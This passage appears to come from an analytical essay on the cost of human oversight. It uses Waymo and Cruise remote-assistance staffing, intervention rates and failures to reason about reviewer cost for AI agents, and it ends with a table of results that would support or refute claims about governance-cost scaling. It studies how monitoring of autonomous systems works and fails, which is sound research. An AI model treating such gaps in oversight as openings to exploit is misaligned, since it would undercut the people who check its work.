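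The number on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so 70 posts require about 300 people on 40-hour weeks. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* wrongly gives the 70 on duty as Waymo's entire remote assistance staff. It also reports that each Waymo depot has about 70 workers, whom the ratio leaves out. Most of their work, such as charging and cleaning the cars, counts as execution rather than oversight.

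A staffing ratio includes the time staff spend waiting, which a count of interventions would leave out. Cruise's vehicles were in a remote session 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so 15 to 20 of them would have kept one assistant busy for 30 to 80 per cent of a shift. The true figure was probably lower, since the car often solved the problem before anyone looked. But Cruise also told CNBC that it answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds, which it could do only by paying people to be available. A study of AI agents should likewise count the hours reviewers spend on standby.

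The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars need help. Cruise said that its cars started a session every four to five miles. Senator Edward Markey later asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all of them declined to give a figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

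Waymo wrote in its reply to the senator that requests for help don't grow in proportion to miles driven, because better software has reduced the number per mile. That claim implies an elasticity below 1 with respect to miles, but miles measure volume rather than capability. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and tracks requests by city and time of day. If it also grouped requests by software version, it could estimate how the need for human help changes as the system improves.

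The number of vehicles per assistant also doesn't measure whether the help works, because it would stay the same if the help were late or wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already begun to pull over by the time video of the crash reached the remote assistants. In a more recent case, Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

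Some of the work falls to people outside Waymo. According to Futurism, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department says police and firefighters have had to move stuck Waymo cars themselves. The ratio also counts people rather than money, so it doesn't reflect that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where wages are lower than in the United States.

Useful figures to publish would be paid assistant hours per hour of driving and incidents per mile, for each version of the software. The equivalent figures for AI agents would be reviewer hours per task-hour and the harm from missed errors, for each model.

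### Results that would count for and against each version

A slope counts as above or below 1 only if its whole 95 per cent confidence interval is on that side of 1. To test the version of the claim about total cost, researchers would compare how fast total governance cost and the value of the agents' work grow. They could measure that value by what customers pay for the work, or by what the firm would have paid a contractor to do it.

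| Version | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task | With the model and residual risk held constant, β is above 1 | β is below 1, or so close to 1 that the difference hardly matters |
| By-share | At a fixed residual risk, governance cost rises faster than execution cost from one model to the next | The overhead ratio stays level or falls, while reviewers catch as many planted errors as before |
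| In-total | Over several years, governance cost grows by a larger percentage than the value of the work | Value grows at least as fast, and the harm from missed errors doesn't rise |

The study could also find that β is above 1 while β + γ is below 1. For any given model, checking costs would then grow faster than task length, as the per-task version predicts. But if a firm lengthened its tasks only as fast as its models' horizons grew, the cost of checking each task would still rise more slowly than capability.
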